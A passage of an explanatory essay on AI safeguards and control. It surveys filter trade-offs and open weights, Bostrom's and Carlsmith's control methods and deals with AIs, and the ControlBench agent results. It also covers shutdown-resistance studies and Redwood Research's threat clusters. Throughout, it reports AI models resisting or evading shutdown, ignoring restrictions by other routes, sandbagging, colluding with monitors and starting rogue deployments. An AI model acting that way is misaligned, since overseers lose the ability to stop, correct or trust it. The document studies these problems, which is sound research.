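In August Anthropic retrained its biology filter on rewritten rules, which reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask Fable about their lab results or a biology course, but professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus. Better filters may not solve this, because the same request can serve a good or a terrible purpose. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research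 on snake venom.

Fable 5 initially applied some safeguards without notifying users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Anthropic changed course within days, after criticism that it was quietly downgrading requests. In an apology that Mowshowitz quotes, the company explains that it hid the safeguards because attackers can probe ones they can see. Visible safeguards therefore have to be broader than hidden ones and will stop more innocent users. Anthropic concluded that users should know what safeguards are in place, even if that means more false alarms. That seems right, since a researcher who doesn't know that a weaker model has answered may rely on a worse answer.

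Verification is the obvious remedy for blocked professionals, but it favours those who look conventional. The security writer Graham Helton compares it with banks' checks on their customers. A bank learns what normal activity looks like and examines whatever stands out. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, he points out that offensive security work is the category that gets the extra scrutiny. Red Team Access requires evidence such as professional certificates, published work or an established business. A gifted researcher with no employer can't get past the lowest tier. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for biologists, open only to selected institutions that have contracts with it. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

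Blocking can also reduce safety. When Anthropic suspended its models in June, defenders lost access too, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration this caused. A flaw that a blocked researcher would have found stays open to anyone who finds it by other means. A false alarm may therefore harm the people the filter is meant to protect.

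### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. The developer's filters, account checks and bans then don't apply, because the user isn't using the developer's servers. The model still has its trained refusals, but users can remove them with further training. A member of the public is then in much the same position as someone who has stolen a closed model's weights, except that having the weights is legal. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability in the model, it can't recall the copies.

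One company's safeguards therefore limit only what its own model adds to what is already available. Anti-Abuse reports that prompts like Amazon's worked on less restricted models, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, so even a perfect filter on Fable would have made almost no difference for that task.

There is a strong case for openness. Researchers can study an open model in ways that a company might not allow. Users don't have to let a company keep their conversations for 30 days or wait for it to vet them. Nobody can switch the model off overnight, so a security team that relied on an open model in June could have kept working through the suspension. Restricted access also concentrates power. Computing describes concerns that vital information about threats was staying within the few large companies that had Mythos, and Anthropic eventually relaxed its confidentiality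 rules.

The main objection to openness is that publishing a model can't be undone and gives attackers everything it gives defenders. How much that matters depends on the model and the field. If a model adds little to what a search engine provides, the case for openness is clearly stronger. In cybersecurity the two sides are more evenly balanced, because defenders can use the same model to find flaws and can send a repair to millions of computers. The objection is much stronger in biology, because a published design for a pathogen could spread in minutes, while a vaccine would take far longer to develop and distribute.

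A delay is useful even if open models eventually catch up. If they match Mythos nine months after Anthropic's approved customers get access to it, those customers have nine months to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model without filters. The benefit depends on how much they repair in that time, which is another reason to give more defenders early access.

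## Limiting what a system can do and shaping what it wants: Bostrom's and Carlsmith's divisions

Most of the safeguards in the cases so far, from separate databases to account checks, limit what a system or its user can do. Trained refusals instead change what the model is inclined to do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this difference to sort the main methods for controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task. Capability control limits what the system can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants.

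Bostrom argues that developers can't establish that a system is safe to release by watching it behave well in a secure environment, however long they watch. A system that plans ahead would behave well while it was weak, whatever it wanted, and stop once it was strong enough to win. He calls this the treacherous turn. Developers also have to put their control methods in place before the system becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it could prevent them from doing so.

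### Bostrom's eight methods

The table lists four methods of capability control, from boxing to tripwires, followed by four of motivation selection.

| Method | What the developers do | Guarantee if it works | Bostrom's main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Confine the system to a few approved channels | Nothing harmful gets out | It may find a gap, or persuade its guards |
| Incentive methods | Put it where cooperation serves its own goals | It has no reason to rebel | Penalties don't restrain a system stronger than everyone else |
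| Stunting | Limit its hardware, abilities or information | It is too weak to do serious harm | If it is weak enough to be safe, it may be useless |
| Tripwires | Test it and shut it down at any sign of danger | Dangerous activity stops early | It may get round any tripwire that people can devise |
| Direct specification | Write out its rules or goals | It acts well even when free | Nobody can state human values precisely enough |
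| Domesticity | Give it modest goals | It has no wish to affect much beyond its task | A "small" effect on the world is hard to define |
| Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for working out the right goals | It does what people would want after long reflection | No separate objection, but developers must still make the procedure its goal |
| Augmentation | Take a mind with acceptable motives and make it more intelligent | It keeps those motives | The enhancement may corrupt them |

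Boxing is easy to set up and combines well with other methods. But even a machine with no robot arms and no internet connection might send radio signals by moving the electrons in its circuits in particular patterns. A metal mesh would block the signals, but only if somebody thinks to install it, and Bostrom wonders how many similar gaps nobody has thought of. The system might also persuade the people who talk to it to let it out. Its owners could restrict it to answering yes or no, which makes persuasion harder but also makes the system less useful. Even total isolation ends when somebody examines the machine, and Bostrom imagines a system that malfunctions in whatever way makes researchers most likely to switch it back on.

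Incentives can come from society or from the developer. A charitable foundation obeys the law whatever its purpose, because the authorities could fine it or close it. Such incentives work on an AI system only while the authorities are stronger than the system. Bostrom suggests that a developer could instead build a system that values secret strings of numbers, called "cryptographic reward tokens", which the operator hands over at a steady rate as long as the system cooperates. Suppose the next token is worth 99% of all the value the system could ever obtain, the one after that 99% of the remainder, and so on. If cooperating keeps the risk of losing the next token below 1%, cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801 of the maximum. If rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of ending up with nothing, rebellion is worth at most 0.98, slightly less than cooperation, so the system cooperates.

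That margin disappears if the system thinks the operator is even slightly unreliable. Bostrom thinks it might, since operators change their minds, raise their standards or become incapacitated. The operator must also be able to tell whether the system's work was good.

Bostrom also describes an incentive that depends on simulation: a system with modest goals might cooperate because it suspects that it is inside a simulation whose makers reward cooperation. The hacking tests of 2026 provide little support for this idea. Claude models kept attacking targets they believed were simulated, although they had no reason to expect a reward for stopping.

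Stunting a system by withholding information is harder than it sounds. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence given only facts about peptide chemistry could infer what instruments chemists use, and even something about the society that built them. He sees more promise in limiting hardware, at least during development, because researchers can then test a system at several levels of ability before it reaches full strength.

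A tripwire might be a fake network port that leads to an off switch, a regular test of the system's abilities, or a check on its internal processes. Its value depends on what people do when it goes off. If impatient managers make a token change and restart the system, they gain nothing. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it rebuilt its overloaded package manager in July 2026.

Bostrom's example of direct specification is Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. If this means making harm as unlikely as possible, a robot will never get to Asimov's other laws, because it can always do something that changes the probability slightly. Human laws are vague too, but judges ignore absurd readings of them. Bostrom also thought it close to hopeless to define a word like "happiness" in computer code. Language models have since learned from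 text what people mean by such words, so this obstacle looks smaller than it did in 2014. But a system can understand what people want without wanting it, and Bostrom warns that by the time a system can fully understand, it may already resist any change to its goals.

Domesticity is easier to specify, because the developer only needs to describe good behaviour in one kind of situation. Bostrom's example is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. But an oracle whose goal is to be right as often as possible has a reason to manipulate people into asking easy questions. Its developers could instead give it a single question, have it shut down after answering, and reset it for the next one.

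Bostrom considers indirect normativity very important because it leaves much of the philosophical work to the superintelligence. Augmentation is mainly for other routes to superintelligence, such as a computer copy of a human brain, because a newly built AI has no acceptable human motives to preserve.

### Why restriction could only be a supplement

Bostrom concludes that capability control is "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". Confining a superintelligence forever would also forfeit most of its benefits. Getting those benefits requires giving the system more influence, and then its motives matter. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, adds a competitive reason. Boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly stall a system, so a less careful developer's unrestricted AI may overtake it. The notes compare capability control to slowing down AI research, which is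 useful while people look for a better solution.

Restriction is important as a temporary measure while developers instil human values in a system. A primitive system can't represent those values, and a very capable one may refuse to adopt them, so developers have to instil them at a stage in between. They could start with simple temporary goals, hold the system's abilities at a safe level, and install the final goals once the system can understand them. Motivation selection then succeeds only if capability control has kept the system from resisting.

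### Carlsmith's option control

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the methods slightly differently, into option control and motivation control. Bostrom had counted incentives as capability control, which is an awkward fit because a reward doesn't limit what a system can do. Option control covers both what a system can do and what it would get from each choice. Developers can restrict a system's options for going rogue, meaning seeking power in ways that people did not intend, or make cooperation more attractive.

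Carlsmith describes three ways to restrict a system's options. The first is to limit its capabilities, for instance by leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training. The second is to secure its local environment, usually the company that runs it. The third is to prepare the wider world, through better cybersecurity, better biosecurity and coordinated government responses, so that an escaped system can do less damage. Bostrom's list has little on this last kind of protection, which still helps after a box has failed. Carlsmith also distinguishes oversight, which reacts to what the system does, from fixed barriers, a distinction that applies in any environment.

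Carlsmith identifies one central difficulty and four that aggravate it. The central difficulty is that an advanced system might use superhuman strategies, which people could not have thought of in advance or would not recognise as they happened. A defender can also lose to a strategy that isn't superhuman. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one guarding a painting in a museum and the other trying to steal it. The guard could think of any particular way to take the painting, but there are too many ways to block them all.

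OpenAI's agents met at most half of this definition of superhuman, because people hadn't foreseen their plans but could easily recognise them. Oversight can stop an unforeseen plan if somebody recognises it in time. If people can't recognise the plan either, neither human oversight nor restrictions designed by people are enough.

Oversight is also scarce, because checking every action costs too much. If a company checks only a sample, it may miss a plan that needs very few harmful actions. Oversight is often slow as well. A monitor may raise an alarm at night, and the person who has to deal with it may not arrive until morning. Carlsmith thinks more computing power and cheap, trustworthy AI reviewers would do much to solve both problems.

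Adversarial behaviour is harder to deal with. A system may hide its abilities during a test, or leave a gap open when its developers ask it to look for gaps. This is difficult to detect because researchers can't just look inside a model and see what it is planning. They can partly address the problem by predicting a model's abilities from its training data and the performance of earlier models. If the model does much worse than predicted, it may be hiding its abilities.

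### When going rogue pays

Carlsmith's other option is to change the system's incentives. In an earlier essay in the same series, he compares a system's best option for going rogue with its best alternative. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company and thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, dislikes lying and stealing, and fears getting caught, and on how satisfied she is with her job.

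Carlsmith gives no formula and doesn't assume that an AI calculates so neatly, but a simple formula shows how the parts interact. If p is the chance of success, the system goes rogue when

p × (value of success) + (1 − p) × (value of failure) > value of cooperating

Suppose the system values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 20. It goes rogue whenever p, its chance of success, is above 0.2. The table starts with a system that has a 30% chance of success and then shows one change at a time.

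| Change | p | Success | Failure | Cooperation | Value of trying | p above which it goes rogue | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 0.20 | Goes rogue |
| Better security | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.20 | Cooperates |
| Worse consequences of failure | 0.3 | 100 | −50 | 20 | −5 | 0.47 | Cooperates |
| A better offer | 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 0.40 | Cooperates |
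| Stronger inhibitions | 0.3 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 18 | 0.33 | Cooperates |

In the last row, motivation control, success is worth less to the system because it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed. Carlsmith thinks researchers have concentrated too much on two extremes: a system they could trust with any amount of power, and safeguards that hold however bad its motives are, as at Redwood Research. Societies prevent most crime with a mixture of constraints and values, for example by making theft difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

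Better security helps against any system that prefers success to failure, even if its developers know nothing else about its aims. But how much security they need depends on those aims. If success were worth 10,000 instead of 100, as it could be to a system that wants unlimited resources, the threshold would fall from 20% to 0.2%. A system that expects its developers to erase it tomorrow might see cooperation as no better than failure, which would make any chance of success worth taking.

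The other changes require more knowledge, because the developers have to find something that the system dislikes or wants. If they offer something it doesn't want, the value of cooperation stays at 20. Carlsmith also rejects punishment as a way to make failure worse, because AI systems may have morally important interests and because he fears a future in which powerful agents threaten each other and carry out their threats. He is more comfortable with withholding a reward, much as it is more acceptable to stop paying a plumber who tried to rob you than to hurt him.

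The comparison also explains why earlier writers expected so little from incentives. They often assumed that the system had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world completely. Carlsmith points out that a system almost certain to succeed hardly needs to consider failure. If its probability of success is 0.99, lowering the value of failure from 0 to −50 reduces the value of trying only from 99 to 98.5. Inhibitions also matter less, because a system with many routes to power can choose one that doesn't involve anything it dislikes. To prefer cooperation, the system would have to value it almost as much as controlling the world.

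### Making cooperation worth more

A smaller offer is enough to satisfy a weaker system. If success is worth 100 to a system and failure is worth 0, a system with a 5% chance of success needs an offer worth only a little more than 5. *Making deals with AIs* (Finlinson and West, 2025) argues for early offers on these grounds. An early misaligned system may be clever enough to scheme but unlikely to escape, so it might reveal its misalignment in return for a fairly small reward.

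*Making deals with early schemers* (2025) uses two fictional models to illustrate the possible benefit of a deal. The earlier model is misaligned but never tries to take over, and nobody discovers its misalignment. Its developers therefore deploy a more capable successor in December 2028 without enough caution, and the successor takes over. A deal with the earlier model might have given the developers the warning they needed.

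Choosing the reward is difficult when the system is hiding what it wants. Carlsmith suggests rewards that are useful for almost any purpose, such as some computing power in a secure environment. Developers could also store a copy of the model and promise to reward it once they understand it better. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that it is an open question whether models can truly want anything. The incentive comparison doesn't depend on the answer as long as offers reliably change what a model does, which experiments would need to test.

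The reward also has to increase the appeal of cooperating more than it increases the appeal of going rogue. Extra computing power might not do this, because it could also improve the system's chance of escape. Developers can reward only cooperation they can verify. For example, if a model admits that it deliberately did badly on a test, they can ask it to do the task properly before they give the reward.

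The system also has to believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what an AI sees, so the AI has little independent evidence that they will keep a promise. Safety testing makes promises even harder to believe, because testers routinely give models false information and invent opportunities to misbehave. Carlsmith says that, as he understands it, Anthropic once offered a model something in return for revealing its true goal and did not follow through. He recommends that developers reserve a channel for honest communication and never use it to deceive.

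Negotiating can reveal that a system is misaligned, since an aligned one would have no obvious reason to bargain. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* proposes telling every system to negotiate as though it were misaligned, so that bargaining would no longer be evidence of misalignment. It also suggests expressing offers in money, which would let a system state a price without revealing its goal.

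The scheme may still fail because it requires people to offer too much. Carlsmith is most optimistic about aims that a system can satisfy soon or with limited resources. If a system wants as much as possible of something for as long as possible, people might have to offer it a large share of the world's future resources, and perhaps more than other AIs that want its help would offer.

### Restriction against a much abler system

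Carlsmith largely shares Bostrom's doubts about restricting a superintelligence. His best guess is that even a minimal one could easily break through today's best defences. But he expects it to face stronger ones, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist and could have spent months improving security and looking for weaknesses. They could also help monitor the new system. In that case the first superintelligence might not have a decisive strategic advantage.

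Whether weaker AIs can help monitor a stronger one depends on their motives. If they are misaligned too, they might collude with the system they are supposed to monitor. Developers can make that harder by testing the monitors with planted examples of bad behaviour and limiting communication between the AIs. But a superintelligence may find ways to collude that people wouldn't think of, so the original problem returns. Carlsmith considers reliance on untrusted helpers extremely dangerous. He would rather build up superhuman oversight from people and AIs that developers have good reason to trust, and for capable AIs that trust probably requires some success at motivation control.

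Imperfect restriction can still be useful. If better defences reduce a superintelligence's chance of success from 95% to 30%, an offer worth 40 is enough in the example above, whereas before it had to be worth more than 95. Escape is still possible, but the system's motives and the developers' offer matter again. This is a weaker guarantee than Redwood wants from control, but a more plausible one at this level of ability.

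Restriction also works better for some tasks than for others. Bostrom notes that people can safely use a mathematical proof from an oracle they distrust, because a simple mechanical procedure can check it. When answers are hard to check, they could verify a random sample, but a correct sample gives them reason to trust the rest only if the oracle can't tell which answers are checkable. Otherwise, a deceptive oracle could answer accurately when it expected people to be able to verify the answer and mislead them the rest of the time.

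This is a problem for Carlsmith's own proposal to concentrate option control on earlier systems. Like Redwood, he hopes for a period in which AIs are useful for safety research but people can still control them. Restriction would keep people safe while these AIs helped develop a mature science of motivation control, which developers would need before building a full superintelligence. But much of this research would be harder to check than a proof, so a misaligned assistant could do it badly on purpose even if restriction kept it from escaping.

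The period may also be short or hard to recognise. Carlsmith expects AIs' abilities to be uneven, so a model that still needs help with ordinary research could already be better than any person at breaking into computers. Competitors may not wait for the science to mature. Still, his proposal is more useful than a general warning that boxes eventually fail, because it gives developers a reason to build good boxes now and something specific to do while they work. Bostrom's plan for instilling values also relies on temporary restriction, so the two disagree mainly about how much people could achieve before restriction fails.

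Developers would also have to decide when they understood a system's motives well enough to rely on them. Good behaviour during the restricted period wouldn't settle this because of the treacherous turn, so developers would need ways to examine the system's motives even when it is trying to hide them.

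## Whether a system obeys a stop or an override: the ControlBench experiment

As long as developers can't be sure of a system's goals, they need to be able to stop it. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment is necessary for AI safety but not sufficient, because a model that usually behaves well may still not yield when someone intervenes. They call the missing property controllability. A controllable system lets people constrain, interrupt, override and redirect it while it runs, and works normally when nobody intervenes.

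Suppose an agent is tidying a company's shared files. A manager constrains it by putting the payroll folder off limits while the rest of the work continues. The manager interrupts it by ordering a halt, and the agent stops at once instead of finishing the batch. The manager overrides it when the agent has decided to delete some old contracts and the manager's decision to keep them prevails. The manager redirects it by giving it a different job, such as listing duplicate files. Each order has to stay in force, so an agent that leaves the payroll folder alone for ten minutes and then opens a copy of it has not accepted the constraint.

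### The tasks and the results

Li and colleagues built ControlBench, a set of 900 written tasks for agents, 150 in each of six risk categories. Each task has an objective, a control condition such as a permission limit or a stop signal, a behaviour that the condition rules out, and a criterion for deciding whether the agent went ahead anyway. In one task, the agent has to write a guide to managing access keys safely, and is told to start by collecting the company's real keys so that it can black them out in screenshots. Language models drafted the tasks using common ways of disguising harmful requests, another model filtered the drafts, and people revised and selected the final set.

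The experiment tested only one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, running in an open-source agent framework called OpenClaw. The agent could read and write files, run commands and use the web. It worked in an isolated container that held fake passwords and keys. Li and colleagues compared three set-ups: OpenClaw alone, OpenClaw with public safety add-ons (SafeSkills), and OpenClaw with a system that selects safety rules for each session and learns new ones from earlier failures (AutoSkills).

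A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the full record of each session, including the commands. It judged the agent's actions, so an agent that opened a password file and then refused to continue could still fail. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent failed to yield.

| Category | What the agent should not do | OpenClaw alone | With SafeSkills | With AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
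| Internal reconnaissance | Gather information about internal systems | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Persistence establishment | Secure lasting unauthorised access | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| Prompt intelligence theft | Extract hidden instructions or private settings | 60–63% | 60–63% | 60–63% |
| Supply chain poisoning, remote code execution and compliance bypass (average) | Tamper with trusted software, run unauthorised commands, evade restrictions | about 50% | about 42% | about 43% |
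| All 900 tasks | | 63% | 58% | 59% |

The averages in the fourth row can be calculated from the overall rates, since all six categories are the same size. Most of the improvement came from those three categories. In internal reconnaissance, SafeSkills changed the outcome of only four or five tasks out of 150, which could easily be due to chance.

Even the overall improvement of five percentage points, or about 45 tasks, may overstate what the safeguards did. OpenClaw without safeguards had 15 minutes per session and up to eight retries, while the other two set-ups had ten minutes and five retries, so it had more time to do something wrong. AutoSkills also learned from earlier tasks in the same benchmark, and the agent still failed 59% of the time.

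The agent often acknowledged a restriction, added a warning and then pursued the forbidden objective by another route. Replit's agent did something similar with Lemkin's code freeze, and the cause may be similar too. AutoSkills inserts its rules into a text file that the agent reads at the start of a session. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding more instructions doesn't make an agent controllable, but weak evidence about barriers that don't depend on the agent following instructions.

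### From written scenarios to deployed agents

ControlBench shows more than a test of chatbot answers would, because the agent ran commands and opened files. An agent that takes a forbidden action in a container is at least capable of taking the same action in a company. But the 63% is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because Li and colleagues selected tasks designed to cause trouble. A deployed agent may also have narrower permissions, or a person may repeat the order when the agent ignores it.

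The score also mixes two kinds of failure. In many of the tasks the request is itself harmful, so an agent that complies has failed both to refuse a bad user and to obey a legitimate authority. Li and colleagues break the results down by type of risk, not by type of order, so the results don't show how often the agent ignored a plain instruction to stop. The 93% for reconnaissance is especially hard to interpret because one of these tasks asks the agent to inspect low-level system information to diagnose a driver conflict, which a real administrator might want done.

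An agent that refused every task would score a perfect 0%, although Li and colleagues' definition requires a controllable system to remain useful. Their argument about alignment also claims a little more than the experiment shows. GPT-5.2 helped with things its developer presumably didn't want, which suggests that its alignment was incomplete. Showing that alignment is insufficient would require a well-aligned system that people still couldn't stop. In response to a similar objection, Li and colleagues argue that people need authority over a system precisely when its default behaviour turns out to be inadequate, which is a good reason to want controllability whatever the benchmark shows.

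### Why a system might resist being stopped

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must also not deceive or manipulate them, must repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must preserve their ability to correct both it and any new systems it builds.

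A system that pursues a goal has a reason not to be corrigible, even if it has no fear of death, because it can usually achieve more of its goal by continuing to run. Suppose an agent values continuing its work at 100 and being shut down at 20, and expects a 50% chance that somebody will press its shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20, or 60. Disabling the button lets the agent continue its work, and if doing so reduces that value by 10, it is worth 100 − 10, or 90.

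Soares and colleagues prove that making shutdown more rewarding can give the agent a reason to seek it. If shutdown is worth 150, the agent gains by being switched off and might do something alarming so that people press the button. The agent has no reason to interfere only when the two outcomes have exactly the same value, and even then it has no particular reason to keep the button working. None of the solutions they examined met all their requirements.

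Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, found a condition under which a system would positively want to keep its off switch. A robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20:

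acting at once = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

switching itself off = 0

waiting for a human who always decides correctly = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot waits because it expects the human to stop the plan only if it is bad. Whether it should wait depends on how uncertain it is about the plan and how much it trusts the human's judgement. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot should defer as long as the human errs less than a third of the time. But if it is 99% sure that its plan is good, it should ignore anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. Ignoring the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But the same reasoning makes a system hard to correct if it is overconfident, and an underconfident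 system isn't much use.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't always enough. Soares and colleagues imagine a system with the goal of maximising people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. For uncertainty to help, the system would have to doubt the goal itself, not just how to achieve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, gather the information it needs, and then decide for itself.

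A more recent approach trains agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter life. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this training reduces performance. In one simple computer game, an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. An ordinary agent tends to press the button and collect more coins, while an agent with the new training presses it only about half the time, however many coins the agent misses as a result.

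### How current models respond to shutdown

Language models don't necessarily calculate like the agents in these theories, so researchers have tested how they respond to a shutdown. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown and kept working between 88% and 95% of the time.

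That version did not instruct the models to allow the shutdown. When the user's prompt did, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else reduced its resistance to 2%. Schlatter et al. also found that models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing orders. This result is worrying under Li and colleagues' requirement of authority, since the system prompt ought to take priority over the user's.

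Google DeepMind's interpretability team then told three models that they could comply by continuing to request the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance, and adds that the study covers a single task in which nobody could get hurt and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems will resist shutdown during a catastrophe. They are less reassuring about emergency stops, because somebody watching an agent delete a database will type "stop" rather than a carefully worded explanation.

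Palisade Research, the organisation behind the maths experiment, reported in February 2026 that it had also seen shutdown resistance in a physical robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it. In all such tests, models may recognise a familiar scenario and behave accordingly. *ShutdownMod* (2026) addresses this weakness by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of agents' work, including real developers' sessions, so that evaluators can create new tests from almost any task.

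An internal OpenAI model responded more mildly to a planned shutdown outside a test. It was working as a researcher's assistant when it read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut it down, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026). The model considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but instead saved handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key, which it used to move itself to the new environment. OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams didn't consider this misalignment, but said that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

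### Accepting a stop and enforcing one

All these experiments test whether a system accepts a stop, which is a matter of motivation control. A developer can also try to guarantee that a stop works whether or not the system accepts it, for example by letting an operator cut off the system's computing power and cancel its access keys from a machine the system can't reach. The agents in the maths experiment could avoid shutdown only because the shutdown mechanism was within their reach. When AISI halted its hacking tests in July 2026, it didn't need the agents' consent.

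Evidence that a system accepts a stop has the same weakness as other evidence of alignment, since a scheming system would obey every stop until disobeying served its goals. Evaluators can test an enforceable stop the way Redwood tests other safeguards, by looking for ways around it. They would have to check for copies running elsewhere and for scheduled jobs like the one OpenAI's model considered. Li and colleagues propose a separate control layer that every command must pass through, but they haven't built it, and the ControlBench results don't show whether it would work.

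Soares and colleagues would not be satisfied with enforcement alone. They think it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", for much the same reason that Bostrom distrusts boxing. Their objection supports working on acceptance too, but it hardly justifies going without an enforceable stop in the meantime.

Acceptance has a practical advantage even over a perfect off switch. *A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022) repeats an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy of a self-driving car that obeys a passenger's order to stop by braking in the middle of a motorway. A cooperative car could pull over first. A cooperative agent could also finish a half-completed database change or leave the database in a safe state, whereas cutting the power might corrupt the data. Operators could ask the agent to stop and give it, say, 30 seconds before they force it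 to. They would have to skip the request if the system might use those 30 seconds to do harm.

### Is control over another agent always good?

Nyholm also questions the assumption that more control is always better. People admire self-control, but they regard complete control over another person as wrong in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. If an AI system were a person, controlling it could be immoral, but not controlling it could be unsafe. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons in the full sense, but thinks that complete control over a very humanlike robot could still be objectionable because it would symbolise control over a human being. Nyholm would therefore prefer to avoid building humanlike robots without a strong reason. The objection doesn't apply to a system that people treat as an extension of their own agency, since controlling it would be closer to self-control.

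According to Chin and colleagues' summary of the exchange, Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable. This seems a good answer when the control in question is the power to stop an AI. An employer can tell an employee to stop a dangerous job without owning the employee, and we don't usually think a hospital wrongs a surgeon by suspending an operation. The power to halt an agent, or to bar it from certain files, is similarly limited because it doesn't require control over everything the agent does.

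The reply is less complete if AI systems have interests. An employee told to stop work can go home, but a system that accepts a shutdown may never run again. Training a system not to object might be more troubling than keeping a switch out of its reach, because the training changes what the system wants. Storing a copy of the system, as Carlsmith suggests for deals with AIs, would make a stop easier to justify because people could reverse it later.

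## A few grave actions or many small ones: Redwood Research's division of threats

A stop order helps only if someone sees a reason to give it and gives it in time. An agent that does all its damage in a single action may finish before anyone can react. If it spreads the damage over thousands of ordinary-looking actions, people have time to react but may never see a reason to. Redwood Research treats these as separate problems, but Kind's table does not.

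### Three clusters of threats

In Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, the organisation's chief scientist, lists the threats that control should address. He considers only what misaligned systems might do to make a catastrophe for humanity more likely, and leaves out misuse. Most of his examples concern agents working inside the company that built them. He sorts the threats into three clusters.

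In one cluster of threats, an agent breaks the company's internal security rules, which Greenblatt calls "internal security invariants" because they must always hold. One such rule might be that a monitoring system covers every agent the company uses. An agent also breaks such a rule if it obtains wider permissions than the company gave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they gained administrator access to a research cluster. If an agent breaks the most important rules, little may be left to constrain it.

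Another cluster is sabotage of safety-related work, in which the agent follows the security rules but does its job badly on purpose. For example, if a company asks an agent to test a new method for detecting dishonest models, the agent could make a good method look useless, and the company might drop it. Agents could also sabotage their work when they write security software, help to train the next model or work on defences against biological weapons.

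The remaining cluster is harm through side effects, where the agent may do its work well but cause damage through something else it does. For example, an agent that helps employees with their code might also persuade them to take safety concerns less seriously.

Greenblatt concedes that the clusters overlap. An agent that leaks the company's research secrets could belong in any of them. A threat in one cluster can also worsen a threat in another, as when sabotaged security software makes a security breach more likely.

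### Concentrated failures

Greenblatt calls a failure "concentrated" if a few actions, or a short period, is enough to cause something very bad. Most breaches of the security rules are concentrated, but sabotage and side effects usually aren't, because the agent has to behave badly repeatedly before the harm becomes serious.

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024) explains why security breaches are different. A rogue deployment is a copy of the model that runs without the developer's safety measures, either on the company's own computers (internal) or somewhere else (external). A system that isn't vastly more capable than people would need a great many actions to gain enough power to cause a catastrophe, and each would give the safeguards another chance to catch it. Starting a rogue deployment takes much less work, so one brief failure of the safeguards can let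 the system take all its remaining actions unobserved.

Redwood therefore wants a safety case to make two separate claims: while the safeguards are running, the AI won't directly cause a catastrophe, and no rogue deployment will begin. Redwood thinks safety researchers should take responsibility for both claims instead of leaving rogue deployments to the security department.

### From low stakes to diffuse control

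The distinction goes back to *Low stakes alignment* (2021), in which Christiano looks for an easier version of the alignment problem to work on. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than the developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. They can therefore correct bad behaviour before anything irreversible happens. This rules out systems that can quickly seize power or corrupt their own training.

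Christiano also gives a mathematical version. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with what an aligned system would have achieved, within some constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

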